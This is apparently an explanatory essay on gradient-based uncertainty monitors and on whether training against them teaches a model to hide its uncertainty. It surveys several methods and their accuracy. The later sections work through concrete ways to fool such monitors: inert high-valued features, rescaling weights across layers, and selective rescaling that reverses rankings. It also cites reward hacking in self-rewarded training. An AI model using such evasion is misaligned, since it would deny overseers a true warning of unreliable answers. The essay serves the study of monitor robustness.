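# Can models trained against gradient-based confidence monitors learn to hide their uncertainty?

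## What would it mean for a model to hide its uncertainty from a monitor?

A neural network gives an answer to whatever input it receives, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. An image classifier that has learned only dogs and horses will still label a photograph of a car as one or the other, and may do so with high confidence. A gradient-based confidence monitor ("the monitor") is one way to catch such answers. It runs part of the network's training calculation on the new input, without changing the network, and measures how much that calculation would adjust the network's internal numbers. Lee and AlRegib (2020) reason in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* that a fully trained network should need little adjustment for inputs that resemble its training data, so a large adjustment suggests an unfamiliar input.

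When the monitor's output feeds back into training, the model is under pressure to look confident. It might learn enough to become less uncertain, or it might stay as uncertain as before and only produce gradients that look confident. No published experiment seems to have trained a model against such a monitor and then checked which happened, so the evidence has to come from related problems.

### From an input to a gradient

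For example, a classifier might label a photograph as a dog or a horse using a single number x measured from it. The classifier multiplies x by a separate weight for each answer, which gives two raw outputs called logits. If x is 2, the dog weight is 1 and the horse weight is 0, then the logits are 2 for dog and 0 for horse. The softmax function turns these into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Dog gets 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 0.88, and horse gets 0.12.

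Training compares this output with the correct label using a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label. Here, the loss is 0.13 if the photograph shows a dog and 2.13 if it shows a horse.

The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each number changed slightly. Software computes it in a backward pass, working from the loss back through the network layer by layer and multiplying rates of change. Training then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with the next example. In the toy classifier with the label "dog", the gradient is −0.24 for the dog weight and +0.24 for the horse weight. With the label "horse", it is 1.76 for the dog weight and −1.76 for the horse weight, so training makes a much bigger correction. These are parameter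 gradients because they are taken with respect to the weights. The input gradient is taken with respect to x, with the weights held fixed. It is −0.12 with the label "dog" and 0.88 with "horse".

Unlike in training, a monitor has no correct label for a new input. Lee and AlRegib use an artificial label, such as one that marks every class as correct at once. A simpler choice is to treat the model's own top answer as the label and sum the squared entries of the parameter gradient, which gives about 0.11 in the toy case. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, take the gradient of the answer's probability instead of a loss. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) adopts an approximation of this kind for language models that reason in steps.

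### Ignorance, expressed confidence and the score

A model's uncertainty can come from real ambiguity or chance (aleatoric uncertainty) or from a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) contrasts a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds in both cases, but they could settle only the Swahili question in advance, by checking a dictionary. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs mainly aims to detect epistemic uncertainty.

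Young (2026) proved in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that textbooks are too simple when they define epistemic uncertainty, as they often do, as the part that more data would remove. In Young's counterexample, all the training examples come from one region, where the labels are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the label in another region. One example from the second region would reveal the bit completely, but even a million more from the first would reveal nothing about it. More training on the same kind of data may therefore leave a model just as ignorant as before, even if its measured uncertainty changes.

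A classifier's expressed confidence is the softmax probability of its chosen answer; a language model can also state its confidence in words. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. For example, a calibrated model should get 80 out of 100 predictions right when its confidence in each is 0.8. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), which gives this example, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found that the large image classifiers of the time were right much less often than their confidence implied. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that some later families of networks are both accurate and well calibrated. But calibration is an average over many answers, so a well-calibrated model can still be very confident in a wrong answer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that a strong classifier got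 wrong with 83% and 88% confidence.

The monitor's score is a third quantity, and it may not match either of the other two. Grünefeld and colleagues tested how well their gradient score separated correct answers from incorrect ones in four language models. They used AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the gradient score reached 0.52, while the models' judgments of their own answers reached 0.69. The gradient score and the models' judgments were only weakly related, with a rank correlation of about −0.2.

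The score may still measure uncertainty despite this result. A model can learn a falsehood thoroughly, so that it is wrong without being unsure in the relevant sense, and Grünefeld and colleagues note that models may be equally confident in their correct and incorrect answers on such questions. But the result does show that the score, the model's self-assessment and the truth of the answer can diverge before anyone trains against the score.

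### Four ways to look confident

Suppose training rewards a model for scoring well on the monitor, and its score then improves on questions it used to find hard. Any of four changes could explain the improvement.

| What happens in training | What the model does not know | Confidence its output expresses | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns the material | Shrinks | Rises, with good reason | Looks confident |
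| The model declines to answer when unsure | Stays the same | Openly low | Looks confident, if the refusal itself produces small gradients |
| The model becomes overconfident | Stays the same | Rises without good reason | Looks confident |
| Only the score changes | Stays the same | Stays the same | Looks confident |

In the strict sense, a model hides its uncertainty when the monitor's score changes but the model's outputs stay the same. This is possible in principle because many different sets of weights give the same outputs, while a gradient also depends on the weights themselves and on the intermediate values inside the network. If the output already showed low confidence, a user could still see the uncertainty there. Hiding is more worrying for inputs like the photograph misread with 88% confidence, where a high score from the monitor might have been the only warning.

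A model that becomes overconfident hides its uncertainty in a looser sense. The monitor no longer flags the answer, but the outputs have changed too, so anyone with a batch of answers marked right or wrong can find the fault by checking calibration. This outcome is also the easiest to reach. In the toy classifier, doubling the dog weight raises the probability of "dog" from 0.88 to 0.98, although the classifier has learned nothing more about dogs. The loss for a dog photograph falls from 0.13 to 0.02, and the sum of squared gradients, computed with the model's own answer as the label, falls from 0.11 to about 0.003. The result would be different for a monitor that supplies a different label. Guo and colleagues describe the same tendency in real networks, which can lower the loss further by raising their confidence once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly.

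Language models drift toward overconfidence under ordinary reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more probable. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes the drift to a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful attempts concentrates probability on them, the model then explores less, and later rounds reinforce a still narrower set of behaviours. Because confidence rose in Ma and colleagues' experiment without a monitor, a rise under a monitor would not by itself show that the monitor caused it.

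Real learning can be hard to distinguish from overconfidence at first. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a language model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, without telling it which were correct. Its accuracy initially kept pace with that of a model trained on the correct answers, but later fell while the reward kept rising. They also trained on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding low-entropy (confident) output. In 22 cases, training strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The same training method can therefore have different effects on different questions, and an average score does not show this. The rewards were based on the model's outputs, not gradients, so the study is evidence about learning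 and overconfidence but not about strict hiding.

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model no incentive to decline. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns 0.1 on average and a refusal earns nothing, which is why *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes such training as encouraging models to guess when uncertain. In this example, a penalty larger than 0.1 for looking unsure would make refusing the better option. The model could also avoid the penalty by making its guess look confident, if it had a way to do so.

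Strict hiding closely resembles gradient masking, which is studied in research on adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a network err). When gradients are masked, they no longer give useful information about how the network's output behaves for similar inputs. They may be tiny, noisy or misdirected, while the output can still change as easily as before.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes masking that a network learns in training from masking that a designer builds in. Only learned masking is at issue here, and it can appear against the designers' wishes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and reports a comparison with reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This research mostly concerns input gradients, whereas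 many monitors use parameter gradients.

A model can hide its uncertainty without intending to. "Hiding" here means only that the monitor's score no longer reflects the model's uncertainty. An optimiser adjusts weights in whatever direction improves its target. If that direction also makes the gradients a worse measure of uncertainty, training will move the model that way, just as it makes the two-weight toy classifier overconfident.

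### How a score becomes training pressure

A monitor creates training pressure if its score has any influence on which weights the model ends up with, so a monitor used only on a finished model creates none.

The most direct form is a differentiated penalty. The developer adds the score to the loss,

total loss = task loss + λ × score,

where a higher score means more apparent uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The optimiser then follows the derivative of the whole sum. Since the score is itself built from gradients, this means taking the derivative of a gradient, which sounds expensive. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that it is practical: the method penalises the size of the loss gradient in image classifiers without computing the full table of second derivatives. Its purpose was better accuracy on new images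 and had nothing to do with monitoring. For concealment, the important feature of a differentiated penalty is that it tells the optimiser how every weight affects the score, including changes that leave the answers alone.

When the monitor's score is used only as a reward, the optimiser gets less information than it would by differentiating through the monitor. The model writes several answers, the monitor scores each one, and training makes the better-scoring answers more probable. Because no derivative passes through the monitor, training directly targets which answers the model gives, and any change in how its gradients are built is a side effect.

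Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, compared two ways of training on a different score, self-certainty, which measures how far a language model's next-word probabilities are from uniform. When they put self-certainty directly into the loss, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. When they used it only as a reward, training was stable, and a three-billion-parameter model improved from 54% to 61% on a mathematics test. But reward-only training failed when a frozen copy of the original model computed the score. Around the hundredth update, the model being trained began to append an already solved problem to its answers, which raised the reward while accuracy collapsed.

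The stability may also be partly due to short runs. Zhao and colleagues compared self-certainty with an entropy reward over two passes through the data. He and colleagues tested several such rewards and saw collapse after roughly four passes, even with their most stable settings. Self-certainty depends only on output probabilities, so neither result shows how a gradient-based score would behave on either route.

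Developers can also put pressure on models without using the score in training, by discarding or retraining the models that a monitor flags. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, compares this kind of selection to asking passers-by to translate a phrase into French, which will probably find a French speaker. Training on the score is more like putting up a poster that offers a million pounds for a particular French sentence. The first person to walk past will claim the money, since anyone can look the sentence up. How well selection works still depends on the candidates and on the test. If 1% of candidate models are sound, and sound models are twice as likely to pass as unsound ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being sound.

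The post concerns detectors of misalignment, but the same calculation applies to a confidence monitor. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, adds that what developers leave out of training determines what they can still measure afterwards. A single rejection reduces their ability to measure only a little. Retraining after every flag, with changes chosen because they made earlier flags go away, reduces it much more, because the developers are then slowly optimising against the monitor, as an optimiser would if flags were penalised in training.

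## How do these monitors compute a score, and how accurate are they?

The designer of a gradient-based monitor must choose what the backward pass starts from, which weights' gradients to use, and how to turn those gradients into one number. These choices affect accuracy and determine whether a large gradient is a good sign or a bad one, which varies among the main methods. Researchers have measured the accuracy of these monitors on ordinary models that had not been trained to satisfy a monitor. Their figures are therefore a baseline and don't show how accurate the monitors would remain if models were trained against them.

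### GradNorm: a small gradient is the warning

Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed GradNorm, a monitor for image classifiers, in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. GradNorm uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the classifier's output is from a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. It then runs a backward pass to compute the gradient of this divergence with respect to the last layer's weights. The score is the gradient's L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

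A classifier usually puts most of the probability on one class when an input is familiar. Moving that output towards equal probabilities for all classes would take a large change to the weights. Huang and colleagues therefore expected familiar inputs to produce large gradients and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) inputs to produce small ones.

The score has a simple formula. Suppose the last layer receives features x₁ to xₘ, the numbers that the rest of the network has extracted from the image. The weight wᵢⱼ multiplies feature i and adds the result to the logit fⱼ of class j. There are C classes, pⱼ is the softmax probability of class j, and T is the temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax and is normally 1. The divergence from uniform is

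D = −(1/C) × Σⱼ log pⱼ − log C.

Its rate of change with each logit is

∂D/∂fⱼ = (pⱼ − 1/C) / T.

A small change in wᵢⱼ changes the logit fⱼ by xᵢ times as much, so the gradient for that weight is

∂D/∂wᵢⱼ = xᵢ × (pⱼ − 1/C) / T.

Every entry is a feature multiplied by a term that depends only on the output. The sum over all the entries therefore splits into two factors:

S = U × V / (C × T), where U = Σᵢ |xᵢ| and V = Σⱼ |1 − C × pⱼ|.

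U is the total size of the features. V is zero when the output is uniform and grows as the probability concentrates on one class. In the toy classifier of dogs and horses, the single feature is 2 and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. U is therefore 2, and V and the score are both about 1.52.

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a classifier for the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used four collections of unfamiliar images and measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that a monitor wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. The best of the earlier methods they compared was the energy score, which needs no gradients and is the logarithm of the sum of e raised to each logit. GradNorm's FPR95 averaged 54.70% across the four collections, compared with 71.03% for the energy score.

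Both factors contributed to the result. U alone gave an FPR95 of 71.00%, and V alone gave 73.18%. Gradients from the whole network gave an FPR95 of 69.35%, which was worse than using those from the last layer. Larger networks were also harder to monitor. In a separate comparison, tripling the width of a 101-layer network raised the FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20%.

GradNorm has performed less well in other tests. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 detection methods under the same rules and found that none was best overall. On ImageNet, GradNorm's AUROC was 0.730 for unfamiliar images that are hard to tell from familiar ones and 0.903 for easier ones, close to the energy score's 0.759 and 0.895. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, GradNorm reached only 0.549 and 0.576, compared with 0.876 and 0.912 for the energy score.

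### The squared gradient norm: a large gradient is the warning

Grünefeld and colleagues derived their gradient score from a definition of epistemic uncertainty. Many settings of a network's weights could fit the training data about equally well, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance of an answer's probability p across those settings.

Nobody can train a large language model thousands of times to measure this variance, so Grünefeld and colleagues approximated it in two steps. The first treats the probability as a straight-line function of the weights near their trained values. If θ* stands for the trained weights, θ for another plausible setting and g for the gradient of the probability, then

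p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + g · (θ − θ*).

The variance of this expression is gᵀΣg, where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each weight could plausibly vary and which weights vary together. For a model with a billion weights, the table would have a billion billion entries. The second step replaces it with the simplest possible table, in which every weight is equally uncertain and varies independently of the others. This is the isotropy assumption, and it leaves

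variance ≈ σ² × ‖g‖².

Here σ² is the unknown variance shared by all the weights, and ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. σ² is the same for every input, so it does not affect how a single model's answers rank, and the monitor leaves it out. A large score means small changes to the weights would noticeably change the answer's probability. The same approach estimates aleatoric uncertainty as p(1 − p), which needs no backward pass. For a longer text, the method averages the probabilities of its tokens (the words or word pieces a language model produces one at a time) and takes the gradient of that average.

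The isotropy assumption is crude, but developers rarely publish a language model's training data, so an outsider who wanted to estimate the covariance instead would have to use other text. That estimate would make the model look too certain about whatever topics the text covers. Grünefeld and colleagues checked this with a small text classifier whose training data they had. The isotropic score had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the score based on the full training data, compared with 0.920 to 0.962 for scores based on a single group of topics.

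They also compared the score with a more direct measurement on small artificial problems, using a random sampling procedure called Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw many plausible weight settings and see how much the predictions varied. Across six classification problems, the rank correlation between the score and this measurement ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. The correlation was lowest for medium-sized networks and recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. A reference method that needs less computation showed a similar pattern up to about 100 million weights. Language models have billions of weights, so applying the score to them assumes that the trend continues.

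This is good evidence that the score tracks uncertainty about the weights, at least in classification. It is a poorer guide to whether a language model's answer is right, as the TriviaQA result suggested. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the gradient score alone had an AUROC of 0.55, the same as the models' judgments of their own answers, and the aleatoric estimate had 0.60. Combining the gradient score with the aleatoric estimate gave 0.63, the best result of any method in the comparison. On TriviaQA, the combination reached 0.61, below the models' own judgments.

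A threshold that works for one model may also fail for another. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the scores of three language models, then applied it to a fourth. The classifier did no better than chance, and in some cases the relationship between gradient size and correctness reversed. If the same can happen between early and late versions of one model, a change in the average score during training would be hard to interpret, whether or not the model had hidden anything.

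### Why the two scores are not mirror images

A low score is the warning sign in GradNorm, but a high score is the warning sign in the squared gradient norm, largely because the two methods backpropagate from different losses. Huang and colleagues showed this by replacing GradNorm's uniform target with the classifier's own top answer. Training had already reduced this loss on familiar images, so they now had smaller gradients than unfamiliar ones. The gradients of the two groups also overlapped much more, and detection became far less accurate.

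Papers disagree on whether unfamiliar inputs produce larger or smaller gradients. Lee and AlRegib, who treat every class as correct, expect larger ones, and *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) predicts the same. *GradPCA* (2025) lists both conventions in its survey of earlier work. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) describes GradNorm as producing larger values for unfamiliar inputs, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues found. A developer who got the direction wrong while training on the score would reward the model for looking unsure.

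However, reversing the sign would not make the two scores agree. In the toy classifier, an input of 2 gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. GradNorm's score is 1.52, and the squared norm of the gradient of that probability is 0.088. With an input of 0.5, the probability drops to 0.62. GradNorm's score falls to 0.12, which indicates more uncertainty, but the squared norm also falls, to 0.028, which indicates less. Both readings make sense. A small input keeps the two logits close together under any moderate setting of the weights, so the classifier is unsure, but different weights would hardly change its answer. The uncertainty is mostly aleatoric, and the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, p(1 − p), rises from 0.105 to 0.235.

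Training a model against GradNorm would therefore favor large features and concentrated outputs, while training against the squared norm would favor answers whose probability barely changes when the weights change slightly.

### Testing whether the gradient is stable

Neither score specifically targets answers that a model gets wrong confidently and repeatedly. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) introduces a method for these errors called Embedding-Perturbed Gradient Sensitivity (EPGS). It is based on the idea that a model learns a well-supported fact from many contexts, so the loss on that fact stays low when conditions change slightly. The loss on an error memorised from a few examples should rise more, even if the model states the error just as confidently.

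EPGS takes the language model's answer and picks out the name or other entity that matters, such as "Christopher Nolan" in an answer about who directed a film. It computes the gradient of the loss on those words with respect to the model's last transformer block, one of the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. It then adds random noise to the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent the question's words) and computes the gradient again. The score is

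‖g‖ × (1 − cosine similarity of g and g′),

where g is the original gradient and g′ is the gradient with noise. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A high score is the warning, and it requires a gradient that is large and also changes direction easily.

Across three language models and four question sets, EPGS separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.97. To isolate confident errors, Liew and colleagues generated five answers to each question and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. On these, EPGS had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. The advantage was sometimes tiny. In one case, EPGS scored 0.766 and a variant of semantic entropy scored 0.761.

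For one model and question set, the method's AUROC varied between 0.69 and 0.80 depending on the amount of noise, although Liew and colleagues describe the method as stable across noise levels. They also warn that it may flag rare but true facts, since a model may have memorised those from only a few examples too.

Accuracy depended heavily on the layer used. GradNorm worked best on the last layer of an image classifier, but EPGS was often close to guessing on the output layer of a language model. With Llama-2 on the SQuAD reading-comprehension dataset, its AUROC was 0.51 for the output layer and 0.69 for the last transformer block. Liew and colleagues suggest that high confidence masks the signal at the output. The gradient formula supports this, because when the target is the model's own answer, every output-layer gradient includes the gap between the predicted probabilities and that target,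 and that gap almost disappears when the model is confident. GradNorm avoids the problem because its target is uniform, and a confident output is far from uniform.

### Comparing gradients with labelled examples

Other monitors compare an input's gradient with those of examples whose outcome is known. The idea came from safety filtering. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) was designed to detect prompts that ask a language model for harmful content. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure", regardless of what the model would have said, and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. Unsafe prompts produced similar gradients in certain parts of the network, while safe prompts did not.

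GradSafe finds those parts with only two safe and two unsafe prompts. It splits the gradient into about 2.5 million rows and columns and keeps those where the unsafe prompts resemble each other and differ from the safe ones. A new prompt's score is its average cosine similarity to the unsafe prompts across those rows and columns. Xie and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most unsafe prompts with few false alarms. GradSafe reached 0.755 on a collection of real user prompts, compared with 0.635 for Llama Guard, a version of the same model that Meta trained for this task.

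Kamat, Blake and Werness (2026), in *Grad Detect*, adapted this approach to predict wrong answers. Their monitor works as follows:

1. It pairs a question with a fixed reply, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", and computes the gradient of the loss on that reply. It uses one weight matrix from each layer of the language model.
2. It compares each layer's gradient with reference gradients. These are averages over questions that the model had answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer.
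3. It passes the resulting cosine similarities to a small neural network, which predicts which of the three outcomes will occur.

Across eleven language models and four question sets, Grad Detect separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.86. On TriviaQA it reached 0.81 to 0.86, compared with 0.74 to 0.81 for semantic entropy and 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's output confidence. It predicted whether a model would decline to answer with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. The backward pass roughly doubles the time needed to answer a question, but using only the last five layers halves the extra time with little loss of accuracy.

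Grad Detect computes its score from only the question and the fixed reply, so two different answers to the same question would receive the same score. The score predicts whether the model is likely to get a question right, but it can't distinguish a good attempt from a bad one. Using it as a reward in reinforcement learning would therefore not favor one answer over another. It could still influence the model if developers put it directly into the loss or used it to choose between finished models.

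| Monitor | Where the backward pass starts | Gradients used | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | Distance of the output from uniform | Last layer | Small gradient |
| Squared gradient norm | Probability of the model's answer | Whole network | Large gradient |
| EPGS | Loss on the key entity in the answer | Last transformer block | Large gradient that changes direction under noise |
| GradSafe | Loss on the reply "Sure" | Selected rows and columns | Similarity to unsafe prompts |
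| Grad Detect | Loss on a fixed reply | One matrix per layer | Pattern of similarities that a trained classifier links to errors |

The reported accuracy figures don't show which language-model monitor is best. All three teams tested semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Its average AUROC was 0.55 in Grünefeld and colleagues' experiments, but it ranged from 0.71 to 0.77 in Liew and colleagues' and from 0.74 to 0.81 in Kamat and colleagues'. The teams used different language models and different ways of marking answers as correct, so a gap of 0.2 between two monitors from different papers may reflect only the set-up. Grad Detect also has an advantage over the squared gradient norm and EPGS because only it learns from answers labelled right or wrong.

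### Are the gradients needed at all?

Igoe, Chung and colleagues argued in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) that gradients are not what makes these methods work. They first pointed out that in GradNorm's formula, U depends only on the features and V only on the output probabilities. The network produces both in an ordinary forward pass, so anyone can calculate the score exactly without a backward pass.

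They then looked for simpler scores that would do better than GradNorm, and found two that don't use gradients. On six pairings of three small image collections, V alone had an average AUROC of 0.935, compared with 0.906 for GradNorm. On ImageNet, V alone did worse than GradNorm, but multiplying the size of the features by the energy score gave 0.879, compared with 0.864 for GradNorm.

The formula also helps explain why GradNorm is erratic on small images. Multiplying V by the size of the features helps only if familiar inputs produce larger features, which varies with the network and the data. It raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.995 for a CIFAR-10 classifier shown photographs of house numbers, but lowered it from 0.974 to 0.896 for a classifier of handwritten digits shown CIFAR-10 images.

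Igoe and colleagues also tested Lee and AlRegib's explanation that large gradients reveal features the network has not learned. If so, gradients from the whole network should be more informative than those from the last layer, because most of a network's layers extract features. Igoe and colleagues built a score that combined the new input with a training example from every class, so that fitting them all would require real learning. But the AUROC was 0.787 with gradients from the whole network and 0.925 with those from the last layer alone. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that, in networks generally, large activations go with large parameter gradients because of the chain rule, so methods based on either may measure much the same thing.

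Gradients contain more information than a loss or an output does. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* notes that a loss is a single number, whereas a gradient has an entry for every weight and shows how each would have to change. This does not show that a particular monitor uses the extra information. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) use the gradient to find the features that contribute most to an image classifier's top answer, suppress them and then compute the energy score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, this reduced the average FPR95 from 26.55% to 7.91%.

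The evidence from language models is mixed. Kamat and colleagues compared Grad Detect with a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The classifier scored 0.69 to 0.77 on TriviaQA, well below Grad Detect, but it used only the last layer while Grad Detect used every layer, which may explain part of the gap. Grünefeld and colleagues' results allow a cleaner test, because their aleatoric estimate needs only a forward pass. Adding the gradient score to that estimate raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.60 to 0.63, a small but statistically significant gain, while the gain on TriviaQA was not significant.

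Igoe and colleagues' objection is therefore decisive against GradNorm but not against monitors that use gradients from deeper in the network. Those gradients also depend on how the later layers would pass a change on to the output, which the activations at that point do not reveal. A model trained to hide its uncertainty from GradNorm can change its score only through the size of its last-layer features or its output probabilities, and a developer can check both directly. A monitor that uses deeper gradients may detect more, but training can also change its score in more ways.

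## Can the score change while the model's uncertainty stays the same?

The score can change while the model's uncertainty stays the same, as arithmetic on very small networks proves. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any published experiment. Some changes to the network alter the score but leave every output the same, so the network's uncertainty has not changed. Others also raise the network's expressed confidence, which makes them easier to detect.

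### A feature that the last layer does not use

GradNorm's formula is S = U × V / (C × T), where U is the total size of the features entering the last layer and V grows as the output moves away from uniform. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Its features have a total size of 3, and the temperature T is 1. Then

V = |1 − 1.20| + |1 − 1.05| + |1 − 0.75| = 0.5

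S = 3 × 0.5 / 3 = 0.5.

This is below a threshold of 2, so the monitor flags the photograph, and rightly, because the classifier is close to guessing.

Adding a feature with a value of 12 and outgoing weights of zero does not change the three probabilities, because the feature contributes nothing to any logit. But U rises from 3 to 15, and the score rises to 15 × 0.5 / 3 = 2.5, so the photograph now passes.

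This works because a weight of zero can still have a large gradient. In the derivation by Huang and colleagues, the gradient for a last-layer weight is the feature multiplied by a term that depends only on the output. For the three new weights, the gradients are about 12 × 0.067, 12 × 0.017 and 12 × (−0.083). Their absolute values add up to 2, which accounts for the whole increase. The outgoing weights can also be nonzero as long as they are all equal, because the feature then adds the same amount to every logit and the softmax cancels it.

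How much the feature harms the monitor depends on which inputs activate it. Suppose a familiar photograph also has features of total size 3, but its probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, so its score is 3.4. If the new feature is 12 for every photograph, the familiar photograph's score rises to 17, and a threshold of 10 again separates it from the unsure photograph. If the feature is active only when the classifier is unsure, the familiar photograph's score stays at 3.4. A feature of 20 would then raise the unsure photograph's score to 3.8, and no threshold could pass the familiar photograph while flagging the unsure one.

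To produce a selective feature like this, the earlier layers would need to pick out the inputs on which the classifier is unsure. The network would therefore still contain information about the uncertainty, in the same feature that raises the score. The uncertainty would also remain visible in V, which is still 0.5. If the three probabilities were exactly equal, V and the score would both be zero, however large the features were.

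### Moving scale between layers

An unused feature can't make a model look more confident to a monitor that treats a large squared gradient norm as a sign of uncertainty, because the feature can only add to the norm. The model needs smaller gradients, and one way to get them is to multiply the weights in one layer by some number and divide the weights in the next layer by the same number.

The smallest example is a network with two weights, f = w₂ × w₁ × x, and a monitor that takes the gradient of f itself. With w₁ = 3, w₂ = 1 and x = 1, the output is 3. The gradient is w₂ × x = 1 for the first weight and w₁ × x = 3 for the second, so the squared gradient norm is 1 + 9 = 10. Any other pair of weights whose product is 3 gives the same output for every x but different gradients.

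| w₁ | w₂ | Output at x = 1 | Squared gradient, first weight | Squared gradient, second weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.73 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.01 | 900 | 900.01 |

The total at x = 1 is w₁² + w₂², which equals (w₁ − w₂)² + 2 × w₁ × w₂. Since the product of the weights is fixed at 3, the total is at least 6, and it equals 6 when the weights are equal. If a monitor reads only one layer, its score has no such lower limit. The first weight's squared gradient is 0.01 in the last row and could be made arbitrarily small, but the gradient in the other layer would then become very large.

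In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that the gradients of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) can change while the function it computes stays the same. ReLUs pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, so multiplying one layer's weights by a positive factor α and dividing another's by α leaves the function unchanged. The first layer's gradient is then divided by α and the other's is multiplied by it. They were studying flatness rather than uncertainty. A network's loss is flat if it barely rises when the weights change slightly, and the idea was that networks with flat loss do better on new data. They showed that the same function can look flat or arbitrarily sharp by several common measures, depending on which equivalent set of weights is used.

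In the two-weight network, the score for an input x is (w₁² + w₂²) × x², so going from the first row of the table to the second multiplies every score by 0.6 and keeps the inputs in the same order. If the old threshold was 8, the input x = 1 used to trigger it and no longer does, but lowering the threshold to 4.8 fully repairs the monitor. Adjusting the threshold also repairs GradNorm if scale moves into or out of the last layer, because U then changes by the same factor for every input.

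However, a developer who never updates the threshold would be misled. A developer who adds the raw score to the loss during training would also be misled, because in this example the model can cut the penalty by 40% without changing any answers.

### When rescaling changes the ranking

Hiding selectively requires a change whose effect depends on the input. Rescaling can have such an effect in networks with more than one path from input to output, even though it leaves the function alone. Take a network with two ReLUs:

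f(x) = 2 × ReLU(2x) + 1 × ReLU(−3x).

Only the left-hand unit is active when x is positive, and only the right-hand unit is active when x is negative. Let x = 1 stand for a familiar input and x = −1 for an unfamiliar one. The model outputs 4 for the familiar input and 3 for the unfamiliar one. The squared gradient norms are 4 + 4 = 8 and 1 + 9 = 10, so the monitor ranks the inputs correctly.

Rebalancing only the right-hand unit changes the sizes of its two weights from 3 and 1 to 1.73 each and leaves the function the same for every x. The familiar input still scores 8, because the right-hand unit is inactive there, but the unfamiliar input now scores 6. The ranking of the two inputs has reversed, and adjusting the threshold can't fix that.

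Rescaling whole layers can also reorder inputs when the monitor adds up squared gradients from several layers. Suppose one input has squared gradients of 4 and 1 in two layers, and another has 1 and 3. The first input has the higher total, 5 against 4. If the first layer's weights double and the second layer's halve, the squared gradients become 1 and 4 for the first input and 0.25 and 12 for the second. The first input's total is still 5, but the second's is now 12.25. The order of the two inputs within each layer has not changed.

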